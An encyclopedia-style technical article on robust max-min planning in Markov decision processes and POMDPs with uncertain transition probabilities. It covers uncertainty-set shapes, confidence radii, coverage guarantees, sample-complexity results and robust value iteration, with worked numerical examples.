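# Robust max-min decision-making in uncertain MDPs and POMDPs

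## Planning when the transition probabilities are unknown

Robust max-min decision-making is a way for an agent to plan a sequence of actions when it knows only roughly how those actions change the world. The agent considers every model it regards as plausible, works out how badly each plan could do under any of them, and chooses the plan whose worst case is best. The method began in operations research, and researchers in artificial intelligence, control theory and formal verification now use it too, mostly for Markov decision processes (MDPs) and partially observable MDPs (POMDPs).

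### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a starting state, rewards and transition probabilities. In each period the agent sees the current state s and chooses an action a. It then moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s, a, s′) and collects a reward r(s, a, s′). "Markov" means that the chances of reaching each next state are assumed to depend only on the current state and action. For example, suppose a machine earns 1 in every month that it begins in working order. Its owner can run it or sell it immediately for 40. If the owner runs it, it breaks down permanently at the end of the month with probability q. Once broken or sold, it earns the owner nothing more.

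A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Under a stationary policy, the choice depends only on the current state ("run the machine as long as it works"). A history-dependent policy can also use what happened before ("sell once it has run for thirty months"), and a randomised policy leaves the choice partly to chance ("sell with probability one tenth each month"). Randomising has practical drawbacks. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) mentions health care, where a doctor would struggle to explain why they chose a treatment by drawing random numbers.

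To compare policies one needs a single number for each. The usual choice is the expected discounted return,

R(π, P) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where π is the policy, rₜ is the reward in period t and the discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value function v(s) is the return that the agent can expect when it starts from state s. If the agent knows P, the highest achievable values satisfy the Bellman equation:

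v(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) · [r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)].

The value of a state is thus the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states. The equation has exactly one solution. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess at v approximates this solution to any desired accuracy, because each iteration multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Taking a maximising action in every state then gives a stationary, deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state, even among history-dependent policies. Most of these properties do not hold in general when P is unknown.

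An example from Grand-Clément's notes has three states: a start s₀, a good state G and a bad state B. From s₀, action a₁ leads to G with probability p and to B with probability 1 − p, and action a₂ swaps these probabilities. From G and B, every action returns the agent to s₀. The agent receives a reward of 1 on leaving G and 0 on leaving B or s₀. It starts in s₀, and the discount factor is 0.9. The agent's choice therefore matters only in s₀, which it visits every second period, and the best action there depends only on p.

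Suppose the agent knows that p = 1. The Bellman equation then gives v(G) = 1 + 0.9v(s₀) and v(B) = 0.9v(s₀). Since G is worth more, the agent takes a₁ in s₀ and reaches G every time, so v(s₀) = 0.9v(G) = 0.9 + 0.81v(s₀). Solving this gives v(s₀) = 0.9/0.19, or about 4.74.

### Hidden states

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP) the agent does not see the state. It receives an observation z instead, whose probability O(s′, a, z) depends on the action just taken and the state now reached. What it can maintain is a belief b, a probability distribution over the states given everything it has observed and done. After each step it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

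b′(s′) = c · O(s′, a, z) · Σₛ P(s, a, s′) · b(s),

with the constant c chosen so that the new probabilities sum to one. Picture a robot that thinks it equally likely that an obstacle does or does not block its path, and whose sensor is right 80 percent of the time. One reading of "obstacle" raises its belief in the obstacle from 0.5 to 0.8, and a second, independent one raises it to 0.94. A robot that simply trusted every reading would sooner or later, as Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, warn, risk a disastrous decision.

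The belief contains all the information in the history that is relevant to future rewards, so a POMDP is equivalent to an MDP whose states are beliefs. This MDP has infinitely many states. An algorithm can find an optimal policy for an ordinary MDP in polynomial time, but the general problem for POMDPs is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every case. The belief update also depends on both P and O, so an agent that does not know them cannot determine its exact belief about the state or the best action to take.

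### Chance and ignorance

The probabilities in an MDP or POMDP describe aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness that more measurements will not remove. Badings and colleagues give the example of a car that reaches a slightly different speed each time the same force is applied, because of effects too complicated to determine. If the driver knows only that the car's mass lies between 950 and 1050 kilograms, that uncertainty is epistemic. The mass is a fixed number that a good scale would reveal, and the range alone gives no reason to think one value likelier than another. An agent that does not know its transition probabilities faces both kinds of uncertainty, because outcomes are random and it does not know how likely each one is.

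In practice, the transition probabilities are usually unknown. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and can only estimate the probabilities from data. In formal verification, engineers check a system against a specification, but the full model is often too large to build, so they sample it instead. Both methods leave statistical error in the estimates. According to *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002), common practice was to ignore this error and plan as though the estimates were correct.

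With a discount factor of 0.99 and a monthly breakdown risk of q, running the machine until it breaks is worth 1/(1 − 0.99(1 − q)), which is 50.3 if q is 1 percent and 33.6 if q is 2 percent. An error of one percentage point in one transition probability therefore lowers the value by a third. It also reverses the decision, because the buyer's offer of 40 lies between the two figures. A fair amount of data would not settle which risk is correct. An owner whose records show one breakdown in 100 machine-months will estimate the risk at 1 percent, but the probability of seeing exactly one breakdown is 0.37 if the true risk is 1 percent and 0.27 if it is 2 percent.

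Errors in the transition probabilities have a large effect because the same probabilities apply in every period, so the errors compound. In *Loss Bounds for Uncertain Transition Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes*, Mastin and Jaillet bounded the reward lost when an agent computes its policy from estimated probabilities but the system evolves according to different, true ones. They did so by tracking how the errors grow as the planner works backwards in time. Maximisation also adds a bias, because when several actions have noisy estimates, the one that looks best is disproportionately likely to have been overestimated.

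Planning on the point estimate does not always fail. Had the buyer offered 20, the owner should keep the machine at either level of risk, so the error would not change the decision. Not knowing the model does harm when the best action differs between plausible models and the wrong choice loses a lot. Early evidence on how often this happens was thin. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, reported a path-planning problem in which a robust strategy had a much better worst-case expected travel time than the classical optimum. Comparing worst cases almost inevitably favours the method that optimises the worst case, so the more informative result is that the advantage remained when they only roughly guessed the level of uncertainty.

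### The max-min objective

The robust planner replaces the single estimate with an uncertainty set U, which contains all the transition functions that it regards as plausible. It then looks for a policy that attains

sup over policies π of [ inf over P in U of R(π, P) ].

The inner part is a policy's worst-case return, and the outer part picks the policy with the highest worst case. ("Sup" and "inf" are the maximum and minimum, in a form that also covers cases where no policy or model reaches the limit.) For the machine, let U contain every breakdown risk from 1 to 2 percent. Running the machine until it breaks returns 33.6 in the worst case, while selling it at once returns 40 whatever the risk. Running it for a while and then selling returns no more than 40 when the risk is 2 percent, so the max-min owner sells at once.

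In exchange, the owner is guaranteed a true expected return of at least the max-min value if the true model lies in U. If the owner built U from data by a procedure that captures the true model with probability 95 percent, the guarantee holds with at least that probability. The guarantee covers only uncertainty about the model. Chance within each model is still averaged, so a robust policy can have a very bad run even when U contains the true model. The robust choice can also lower the expected return. If the risk was really 1 percent, the owner gave up about 10 by selling.

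The formula can be read as a zero-sum game. The agent commits to a policy, then an imagined adversary, usually called nature, inspects the policy and picks the model from U that minimises the agent's return. Nature is a device for finding the worst case, not a claim that the world is hostile, and it allows theorists to use results about games. In the formula above, the agent may adapt its actions to what it has seen, whereas nature fixes one P for good. Letting nature choose again in every period gives a different game.

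In the three-state example, an agent that knows only that p is either 0 or 1 has U = {0, 1}. Nature's choice of p then determines which of the two actions can lead to G. An agent that always takes a₁ never reaches G if p = 0, and neither does one that always takes a₂ if p = 1.

The objective is the same for POMDPs, but the policy can depend only on observations and past actions, and the uncertainty set may cover the observation function O as well as P. Even evaluating a given policy requires computing nature's best reply to it, which *On Evaluating Policies for Robust POMDPs* (Krale, Bovy and colleagues, 2025) describes as computationally challenging.

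A Bayesian planner would instead put a prior probability distribution over the models, update it on the data and maximise the return averaged over the updated distribution. For example, an owner who considered risks of 1 and 2 percent equally likely would expect about 41.9 from running the machine and would keep it.

### Origins

Work on MDPs with unknown transition probabilities is nearly as old as MDPs themselves, and includes Silver's *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards* (1963). The max-min version goes back at least to *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities* (Satia and Lave, 1973), which treats both the game against nature and the Bayesian formulation, and uses solutions of the game to bound the Bayesian return. *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities* (White and Eldeib, 1994) describes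 the plausible probabilities by linear inequalities, which can express both statistical confidence limits and verbal statements of likelihood. *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Givan, Leach and Dean, 1997) uses a simpler description, with a lower and an upper bound on each transition probability and reward. The journal article, *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* (2000), presents these models as a special case that can be solved efficiently.

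Satia and Lave, like White and Eldeib, described the uncertain transition probabilities with polytopes, which are sets bounded by linear inequalities. Iyengar objected that nobody had explained how to construct these sets, and that solving the robust problem took at least an order of magnitude more computation than solving the ordinary one. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) addressed both problems by building their sets from likelihood regions and entropy bounds, and showed that for these sets robustness requires practically no extra computation. Iyengar (2005) independently reached similar results and identified the condition the method depends on, rectangularity, which requires that nature's choice in one place does not restrict its choices elsewhere.

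Robust methods for POMDPs came after those for MDPs. In *Robust partially observable Markov decision process*, Osogami (2015) studied POMDPs whose parameters the agent knows only to lie in a given region. Osogami proved that the robust value function, like the ordinary one, is convex in the belief, and used this to build a value-iteration algorithm.

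## Building the uncertainty set from data

A very large uncertainty set would almost certainly contain the true model, but the worst-case value it guarantees would be too low to be useful. The planner therefore wants the smallest set that the data can justify.

The data are usually counts. If the agent has taken action a in state s on n occasions and k of them led to s′, the estimate of P(s, a, s′) is p̂(s′) = k/n. For each state-action pair, the planner builds a set of alternative distributions p around the estimate p̂. It assumes that nature's choice at one pair does not restrict its choice at another, a condition called (s,a)-rectangularity. Some planners instead derive the set from a Bayesian posterior, as described later.

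### Shapes and what they assume

The simplest set gives each probability an interval:

ℓ(s′) ≤ p(s′) ≤ u(s′) for every s′, with Σ p(s′) = 1.

Every probability has its own margin of error, and the errors are linked only because the probabilities must sum to one. If all the margins equal ρ, the set is an L∞ ball, max |p(s′) − p̂(s′)| ≤ ρ. An L1 ball limits the total error instead:

Σ |p(s′) − p̂(s′)| ≤ ρ.

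Nature can then move at most ρ/2 of probability from some next states to others. Half the L1 distance is the total variation distance. In both balls, an error of 0.05 counts the same whether the estimate was 0.5 or 0.01, and nature can put some probability on next states that never appeared in the data.

A Kullback-Leibler (KL) ball measures error relative to the estimate:

Σ p(s′) ln(p(s′)/p̂(s′)) ≤ ρ.

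If p̂(s′) is zero, p(s′) must be zero too, because otherwise the sum is infinite. However large its radius, the ball can therefore contain the true distribution only if every possible next state appears in the data. This is a strong assumption, because a next state with probability 1 percent has a 37 percent chance of not appearing in 100 observations. Swapping p and p̂ in the formula gives the likelihood regions that Nilim and El Ghaoui used, which don't have this problem. The chi-squared ball, Σ (p(s′) − p̂(s′))²/p̂(s′) ≤ ρ, does have it, because it also measures error relative to the estimate.

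Wasserstein balls need a distance d between states. Let m(s′, s″) be the amount of probability moved from s′ to s″ in turning p̂ into p. The ball contains every p for which

min over m of Σ d(s′, s″) · m(s′, s″) ≤ ρ.

This suits errors that shift an outcome slightly. A robot with slipping wheels may well stop one cell away from where the model predicts, but it is very unlikely to stop on the other side of the building.

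Intervals and L1 balls are special cases of the polytope Ap ≤ b, which can also encode a judgement such as "a breakdown is at most half as likely as a minor fault".

Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, used a contamination set, which contains the mixtures (1 − R)p̂ + Rq for every distribution q. In effect, nature chooses the next state with probability R, and otherwise the next state is drawn from the model p̂. This set lies inside the total variation ball of radius R, so the ball is at least as conservative, since enlarging a set can't raise the worst-case value. Wang and Zou mistakenly infer from the inclusion that the ball is less conservative.

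### Working out a radius

Suppose a machine can end each month working, worn or broken. In 100 monthly records for one state-action pair, it ended 80 months working, 15 worn and 5 broken. How large must an L1 ball be to contain the true distribution with 95 percent confidence?

The L1 distance between two distributions is twice the largest difference in the probability they give to any event, where an event is a set of next states. With m next states there are 2^m − 2 events to check, leaving out the impossible one and the certain one. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, implies that the observed frequency of a given event falls short of its true probability by ρ/2 or more with probability at most exp(−nρ²/2). The chance that this happens for at least one event is no more than the sum of the separate chances. Setting that sum equal to the permitted failure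 probability δ gives

ρ = √((2/n) · ln((2^m − 2)/δ)).

Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025) use this radius in *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* and credit it to Weissman and colleagues (2003). For the machine, m = 3, n = 100 and δ = 0.05, so ρ = √(0.02 · ln 120) ≈ 0.31. With 1,000 records, ρ would be about 0.10. The radius is proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times the data.

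A radius of 0.31 lets nature move 0.155 of probability, which could raise the breakdown risk from 5 percent to more than 20 percent. Intervals can bound this risk more tightly. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact binomial distribution of the count k and contains the true probability with confidence at least 1 − α. It runs from B(α/2; k, n − k + 1) to B(1 − α/2; k + 1, n − k), where B(q; x, y) is the q-quantile of the beta distribution with parameters x and y. If the owner divides the 5 percent failure probability equally among the three outcomes, the interval for a breakdown runs from 1.2 to 12.8 percent.

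However, intervals are not always tighter. With ten equally frequent next states and the same 100 observations, the L1 ball lets nature move 0.22 of probability, while Hoeffding intervals with the same overall confidence let it move up to 0.60. Small errors in many intervals can all shift probability toward worse states, and only the ball limits their total.

So far the confidence covers a single state-action pair. To cover all pairs at once, the planner again adds up the failure probabilities (a union bound) and allows each pair only δ/(|S||A|), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For intervals, the divisor is the number of unknown transition probabilities. The radius grows only modestly because δ appears inside a logarithm. With 1,000 pairs like the machine's, the radius at 100 observations rises from 0.31 to 0.48, and about 245 observations per pair would bring it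 back to 0.31.

These calculations assume that the planner builds the set once. If the planner rebuilds it as data come in and every version must contain the true model, the union bound must also cover the updates, as it does in *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026). For example, the planner can allow the t-th update a failure probability of δ/(t(t + 1)), since these probabilities sum to at most δ.

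### The coverage guarantee

Let P* be the true model and U the set built from the data, with Pr(P* ∈ U) ≥ 1 − δ. The planner computes a policy π and its worst-case value v = inf over P in U of R(π, P). If P* belongs to U, then R(π, P*) ≥ v, because the lowest value over a set cannot exceed the value at one of its members. It follows that

Pr(R(π, P*) ≥ v) ≥ 1 − δ.

The proof does not require π to be optimal, so the guarantee also holds for an approximate planner as long as v is a lower bound on the policy's worst-case value over U. The same data can be used to choose the policy and to evaluate it, because if U contains the true model, the worst-case bounds hold for all policies at once. Point estimates lack this property. A policy can also achieve v when U does not contain the true model, so the probability that the guarantee fails is often lower than δ.

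### Transitions whose probability may be zero

An interval such as [0, 0.2] allows nature to delete a transition. For example, a robot may push at a door until it opens, with probability p at each attempt. The robot eventually gets through with probability 1 if p is positive, however small, but never if p is zero. The worst-case probability of getting through is therefore 0 for the interval [0, 0.2] and 1 for [0.0001, 0.2].

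Discounting removes the jump. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward of 1 for getting through, the robot's expected return is p/(1 − 0.99(1 − p)), which is 0 for p = 0 and only about 0.01 for p = 0.0001. The difficulty therefore arises mainly with undiscounted objectives, where algorithms often start by finding which states can reach which others. For this reason, Suilen, Badings and colleagues define interval MDPs so that a transition either has probability zero in every model or has a positive lower bound. According to *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026), standard robust algorithms can handle lower bounds of zero when the objective is simply to reach a target. Zero bounds cause problems for more general temporal-logic objectives, such as repeatedly returning to a charging point, because nature can then change the graph on which the objective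 depends.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a Clopper–Pearson interval never proves a transition absent, however often the agent fails to observe it. After 100 trials without an occurrence, the 95 percent interval still reaches up to 3.6 percent. To rule a transition out, the planner must know something beyond the data, either the transition graph or a minimum probability for every transition that exists. If that minimum were 5 percent, 100 trials would miss an existing transition at most 0.6 percent of the time.

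If the graph is known, the usual remedy is to replace a lower bound of zero with a small positive number. This preserves the graph, but the answer can then depend heavily on that number, which the data don't determine. With a lower bound of 0.0001, the robot at the door needs 10,000 attempts on average in the worst case, and with 0.00001 it needs 100,000.

### Sets that change as data arrive

*Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that alternates between planning and learning. The method computes a robust policy for the current intervals. If that policy's worst-case value is too low, the method gathers more data by following the policy that would be best under the most favourable model, then updates the intervals and plans again. The user can stop at any point and keep the latest robust policy.

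One version of the method uses Hoeffding intervals. The other uses what the paper calls linearly updating intervals. Each of these has bounds ℓ and u and two weights, n₁ ≤ n₂, which express how many observations the current interval is worth. If N new trials produce the transition k times and the observed frequencies are compatible with the old intervals, the new bounds are

ℓ′ = (n₂ℓ + k)/(n₂ + N) and u′ = (n₂u + k)/(n₂ + N),

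and both weights grow by N. In the experiments, each interval started at almost [0, 1] with weights 5 and 10. Seeing a transition 3 times in 10 trials would narrow it to about [0.15, 0.65]. If the frequencies conflict with the old intervals, the formula uses the smaller weight n₁ for the bounds concerned. The old interval then counts for less, and the new one can even be wider.

Suilen and colleagues tested the method on six benchmarks, including a betting game, a grid with slippery cells and a 30-state chain, and repeated each experiment 100 times. On every benchmark, the linearly updating intervals were the first to yield an optimal policy, though Hoeffding intervals did about as well on the chain and the grid. On the chain, UCRL2, an established reinforcement learning algorithm, recovered from a bad estimate only after 100,000 trajectories, whereas both interval methods needed about 100.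 Planning on point estimates often overestimated the policy's performance, while the interval methods rarely did.

The experiments also swapped the chain's transition probabilities after 100 to 100,000 trajectories, so that the best action became the worst. The linearly updating intervals, with their weights capped to stop old data from dominating, were the only ones to reach an optimal policy both before and after the change. The paper left Hoeffding intervals out of this test because their guarantee assumes a fixed distribution.

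The new intervals lack the coverage guarantee, however. Their width shrinks in proportion to 1/N, while the sampling error shrinks only as 1/√N, so they eventually become narrower than the data justify. After a first batch of 1,000 trials, the interval is about 0.01 wide and contains a true probability of one half only about 27 percent of the time. The good benchmark results are evidence that such intervals can guide planning well, but a safety engineer could not rely on their worst-case value as a bound. The Hoeffding intervals also need a correction. The paper's formula divides their width by the number of transitions, when a union bound should divide the error rate, so the intervals are too narrow if the formula is taken literally.

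### Shared structure

Knowing the system's structure can shrink the uncertainty set without new data. In a factored MDP, the state consists of several components, and each component's next value depends on only a few others. Consider ten computers in a ring, each working or failed, where a computer's chance of failing depends on its own state and that of its two neighbours. For each action, the structure reduces what must be estimated from 1,024 distributions, each over up to 1,024 next states, to 80 two-outcome distributions, one for each computer and each of the eight combinations of its own state and its neighbours' states. Each estimate can use every observation of those three computers in the relevant combination, regardless of the states of the other seven.

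A joint probability is now a product of uncertain numbers, and the set of such products is generally not convex, which makes nature's minimisation hard. Schnitzer and colleagues' 2025 paper replaces this set with a slightly larger one that a linear program can handle. Multiplying the interval bounds gives a crude version. McCormick envelopes, which are linear inequalities that enclose a product tightly, give a better one. For instance, if p ≥ p₀ and q ≥ q₀, then (p − p₀)(q − q₀) ≥ 0, so pq ≥ p₀q + q₀p − p₀q₀. Three similar inequalities follow from the other pairs of bounds. The coverage guarantee still holds because the larger set contains the original.

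On seven benchmarks, the McCormick version matched the exact worst-case values to the precision reported, whereas multiplying the bounds gave values 8 to 36 percent off. On an aircraft collision problem, the McCormick version took 44 seconds and the exact method took 2,536. To reach a certain guaranteed value on that problem, Schnitzer and colleagues needed 1,000,000 trajectories with a planner that ignored the problem's structure, 300,000 with factored L1 balls, 100,000 with multiplied intervals, and 60,000 with McCormick envelopes. These results assume that the planner knows the dependencies. A wrong independence assumption could exclude the true model from the uncertainty set, and more data would not correct the error.

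Transitions can also share unknown parameters. In *Robust Parameter Learning*, a Mars rover communicates over two unreliable channels, and the probability of success at each position is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, with known coefficients v₁ and v₂ and unknown reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂. An interval for the success probability at one position therefore restricts the reliabilities, which in turn restrict the success probabilities at other positions. Suppose data from two positions put θ₁ between 0.6 and 0.7 and θ₂ between 0.8 and 0.9. At a third position, where v₁ = v₂ = 0.5, the success probability must lie between 0.7 and 0.8, even if the rover has never been there. Schnitzer and colleagues obtained substantially tighter sets this way than with separate intervals. But the shared parameters couple nature's choices across states, which makes exact planning NP-hard in general, so they too plan with larger, simpler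 sets.

### Guarantees for environments not yet seen

All these sets describe one fixed environment, but a drone's environment changes with each day's weather. A set that covered every possible day might leave no policy with a useful guarantee. In *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) instead treat each day's environment as a random draw from an unknown distribution. They bound the probability that a policy will do worse than a stated level on the next draw. Their method builds on the scenario approach, an optimisation technique for drawing conclusions about unseen cases from a random sample.

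A planner tests a fixed policy in N randomly drawn environments and records its lowest performance. If the chance of doing worse than this in a new environment were greater than ε, all N test environments would have avoided the worst ε of cases, which happens with probability at most (1 − ε)^N. With N = 300, the planner can be 99 percent confident that the risk of doing worse is at most 1.5 percent. This calculation assumes that the planner knows the policy's exact performance in each test environment, but in practice it has only trajectories. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore learn an interval MDP for each environment and compute the policy's worst-case value in it. They use Wilson score intervals (another method designed for binomial counts) and a union bound over transitions. Each worst-case value is a valid lower bound with probability 99.99 percent, and their theorem still holds if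 a few fail.

The drone experiment used 300 environments to find a policy and another 300 to test it. The lowest of the 300 computed bounds on the probability of reaching the target without a crash was 0.71, almost the same as the true minimum of 0.711, which was not available to the algorithm. With 99 percent confidence, the theorem limits the risk of falling below 0.71 in a new environment to 2.7 percent. When the policy was tested in 1,000 new environments, it fell below 0.71 in 0.3 percent of them.

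The 2.7 percent bound exceeds the observed risk of 0.3 percent mostly because the bound must hold with high confidence. By symmetry, a new environment is the worst of 301 with probability 1/301, or 0.33 percent, so the observed risk is close to the expected average. Users who accept more risk can discard the worst test environments to get a higher performance guarantee. For the drone, discarding ten raised the risk bound to 7.5 percent and the observed risk to 5.7 percent.

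The method does not cover weather from outside the sampled distribution, and it needs a lot of data. The experiments used up to a million trajectories in each environment, which is feasible in simulation but not with a real drone.

### How many samples a robust policy needs

Another question is whether learning a robust policy takes more samples than learning a standard one. In the usual formulation, a simulator generates transitions from an unknown nominal model, and the real system may differ from that model by up to a fixed radius ρ. Because ρ bounds the mismatch between the simulator and the real system, it does not shrink as samples accumulate. The planner wants a policy whose worst-case value over all models within ρ of the nominal one is within ε of the best possible.

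For an ordinary MDP with rewards between 0 and 1, the number of samples required is of the order of |S||A|H³/ε², where H = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of periods that matter. Early bounds for robust learning were all higher, but nobody knew whether robust learning needed more samples or the bounds were higher than necessary. Wang and Zou showed that with contamination sets, a robust version of Q-learning, a standard algorithm, converges as fast as the original up to a constant factor. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* that the answer depends on the shape of the set. Learning a robust policy with total variation balls never takes more samples than learning an ordinary one and can take far fewer, but with chi-squared balls it can take many more.

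*Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) gives the best bounds for KL balls and lists the best known bounds for other shapes. The table shows these bounds as multiples of the ordinary sample requirement, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the table, p_min is the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model.

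| Ball of radius ρ | Multiple of the ordinary requirement | Example with H = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | min(1, 1/(ρH)) | 0.1 if ρ = 0.1 |
| Chi-squared | at least 1 + ρH, at most 1 + max(ρ, √ρ)H | about 100 if ρ = 1 |
| KL, 1/H ≤ ρ < 1 | at least max(1, ρe^ρH, ρ²/(p_min H)), at most 1 + min(e^(ρ/p_min), √ρ/p_min, 1/p_min) + √ρH | between 11 and 64 if ρ = 0.1 and p_min = 0.01 |

Total variation balls reduce the number of samples needed for learning because nature can send the agent to the worst state with probability ρ in every period, whatever the agent does. With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.1, the robust values of the best and worst states can therefore differ by at most about 9, compared with up to 100 in an ordinary MDP, so errors in the estimated probabilities matter less. The drawback is that long-term plans lose most of their value in the robust problem.

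Chi-squared and KL balls let nature multiply small probabilities. In a chi-squared ball of radius 1, an event with a nominal probability of 1 percent can reach 11 percent. The learner must therefore estimate the probabilities of rare events accurately, which takes many samples and is why p_min appears in the KL bounds. The best earlier upper bound was on the order of |S||A|H⁴/(p_min ε²). In the table's example, that is 10,000 times the ordinary requirement, compared with 64 for the new bound. Wang and colleagues also show that once ρ reaches ln(1/p_min), nature can send the agent to any possible next state. Only the list of possible next states then matters, and about |S||A|/p_min samples suffice to find it, regardless of ε and H.

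For total variation balls and long-run average reward, *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also gives matching upper and lower bounds on the number of samples needed. Robustness requires additional samples once the required accuracy is finer than a threshold proportional to the ball's radius.

These results assume a simulator that can sample a transition from any state. An agent that learns by acting must reach a state before it can learn about it, and under the worst-case model it may often visit states that it rarely reaches in the training environment. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) measures this mismatch by a visitation ratio C. It proves that, in the hardest cases, the agent's total shortfall from the best robust policy over K episodes grows at least in proportion to √(CK) for total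 variation, KL and chi-squared balls.

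## The robust Bellman equation and its algorithms

When nature chooses the transition probabilities for each state-action pair separately, the planner can find the worst case one step at a time. Let U(s, a) be the set of plausible next-state distributions for the pair (s, a). The robust Bellman operator T turns any guess v at the values of the states into a new guess Tv:

(Tv)(s) = maxₐ min over p in U(s, a) of Σₛ′ p(s′) · [r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)].

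The minimum is the only difference from the ordinary Bellman equation. If v = Tv, then v solves the robust Bellman equation, and v(s) is the highest worst-case return that the agent can guarantee from s. For the machine with a breakdown risk between 1 and 2 percent, the equation for the working state is

v = max(40, min over q of [1 + 0.99(1 − q)v]).

Nature picks q = 0.02, and the solution is v = 40. Running the machine for one more month would be worth 1 + 0.9702 · 40 ≈ 39.8, slightly less than the buyer's offer.

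To see that the equation has exactly one solution, suppose that two guesses v and w differ by at most d in every state. For any action and any distribution p, replacing w with v changes the sum by at most γd, because the probabilities sum to one. If every number in a collection changes by at most γd, then so do the smallest and the largest. Taking the minimum over p and then the maximum over a therefore leaves a difference of at most γd, and

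maxₛ |(Tv)(s) − (Tw)(s)| ≤ γ · maxₛ |v(s) − w(s)|.

T is thus a contraction, so it has exactly one fixed point, and applying T repeatedly converges to that point from any start. Grand-Clément points out that this proof doesn't use rectangularity. But without rectangularity, the fixed point may lie below the true max-min return, because T lets nature combine parts of different models even when the uncertainty set doesn't contain the resulting model.

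### Evaluating a fixed policy

When the agent's stationary policy π is fixed, finding its worst-case return amounts to solving an ordinary MDP with the same states, in which nature acts. In state s, nature chooses next-state distributions from the uncertainty sets for that state, and its reward is the negative of the agent's expected reward. Nature's choice and the agent's policy together determine the distribution of the next state.

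In the three-state example, suppose a policy chooses a₁ with probability 0.8 in s₀. Nature has two actions there, p = 0 and p = 1. Nature picks p = 0 because the agent then reaches G only 20 percent of the time, and the worst-case value of s₀ is 0.9 · 0.2/0.19 ≈ 0.95.

Since nature's problem is an MDP, it has a stationary, deterministic solution, which is a single model in U that is worst for π from every starting state. The uncertainty sets must be rectangular, because otherwise nature's problem would not be an MDP. They need not be convex, just as an ordinary MDP does not need a convex set of actions.

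### Solving nature's inner problem

Every application of T requires one minimisation for each state-action pair, and the shape of the uncertainty set determines how hard each minimisation is. The total worth of landing in s′ is x(s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′), and the minimisation finds the distribution in U(s, a) with the lowest average x.

When each transition probability is only known to lie in an interval, a greedy procedure finds the worst-case distribution. Suppose three next states have values 10, 4 and 0, and their probabilities lie in [0.5, 0.8], [0.1, 0.4] and [0.05, 0.3], respectively.

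1. Give each next state its lower bound. This uses 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.65 of the probability and leaves 0.35.
2. Fill the worst next state up to its upper bound. The state worth 0 takes 0.25 and reaches 0.3, which leaves 0.10.
3. Continue with the next worst. The state worth 4 takes the remaining 0.10 and reaches 0.2.

The result is (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), with an average of 5.8, compared with 7.3 under the nominal distribution (0.65, 0.2, 0.15). The procedure is optimal because it leaves no way, within the intervals, to lower the average by moving probability from a better state to a worse one. Sorting the next states by worth takes the most computation. Checking every corner of the set also works but can take far longer. With 20 next states that each have the interval [0.025, 0.075], the set has 184,756 corners.

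For an L1 ball of radius ρ, nature moves up to ρ/2 of probability to the worst next state, taking it first from the best next state, then from the next best if needed. With radius 0.3 around the same nominal distribution, nature moves 0.15 from the state worth 10 to the state worth 0. This again gives the worst-case distribution (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) and an expected value of 5.8.

A Kullback-Leibler ball has curved edges, so greedy filling does not work. The planner can instead introduce a price β that nature pays for each unit of divergence from the estimate. At a fixed price, nature minimises Σ p(s′)x(s′) + β Σ p(s′) ln(p(s′)/p̂(s′)), and the solution is

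p(s′) = c · p̂(s′) · exp(−x(s′)/β),

where c makes the probabilities sum to one. Each estimated probability thus shrinks by a factor that depends on how good the next state is. Substituting this solution leaves a problem with a single unknown, known as the dual:

max over β > 0 of [−β ln Σₛ′ p̂(s′) exp(−x(s′)/β) − βρ].

The bracket is concave in β, so a one-dimensional search finds its maximum however many next states there are. For the same nominal distribution and ρ = 0.1, the maximizing β is about 9.4. Nature's distribution is then roughly (0.44, 0.26, 0.30), and the worst-case average is about 5.5. Unlike the L1 solution, this distribution also raises the probability of the middle state. Wasserstein balls have a similar one-dimensional dual, in which the unknown is the penalty for moving probability over a unit of distance.

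Under a weaker condition, s-rectangularity, nature still chooses separately for each state but jointly for all the actions in it, for example by dividing one error budget among them. The agent may then gain by randomising, so the maximum in T ranges over probability distributions on the actions, and each update becomes a small zero-sum game. Grand-Clément shows that the agent needs to randomise over at most a few actions if the uncertainty has few dimensions. If a state's transition probabilities depend linearly on one unknown number, mixing two actions is enough.

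### Value iteration and policy iteration

Robust value iteration applies T until the values settle:

1. Start from any guess v, such as zero everywhere.
2. For every state-action pair, compute the worths x(s′) and solve nature's inner problem.
3. In every state, replace v(s) with the largest of the worst-case averages.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no value changes by more than ε(1 − γ), then take a maximising action in every state.

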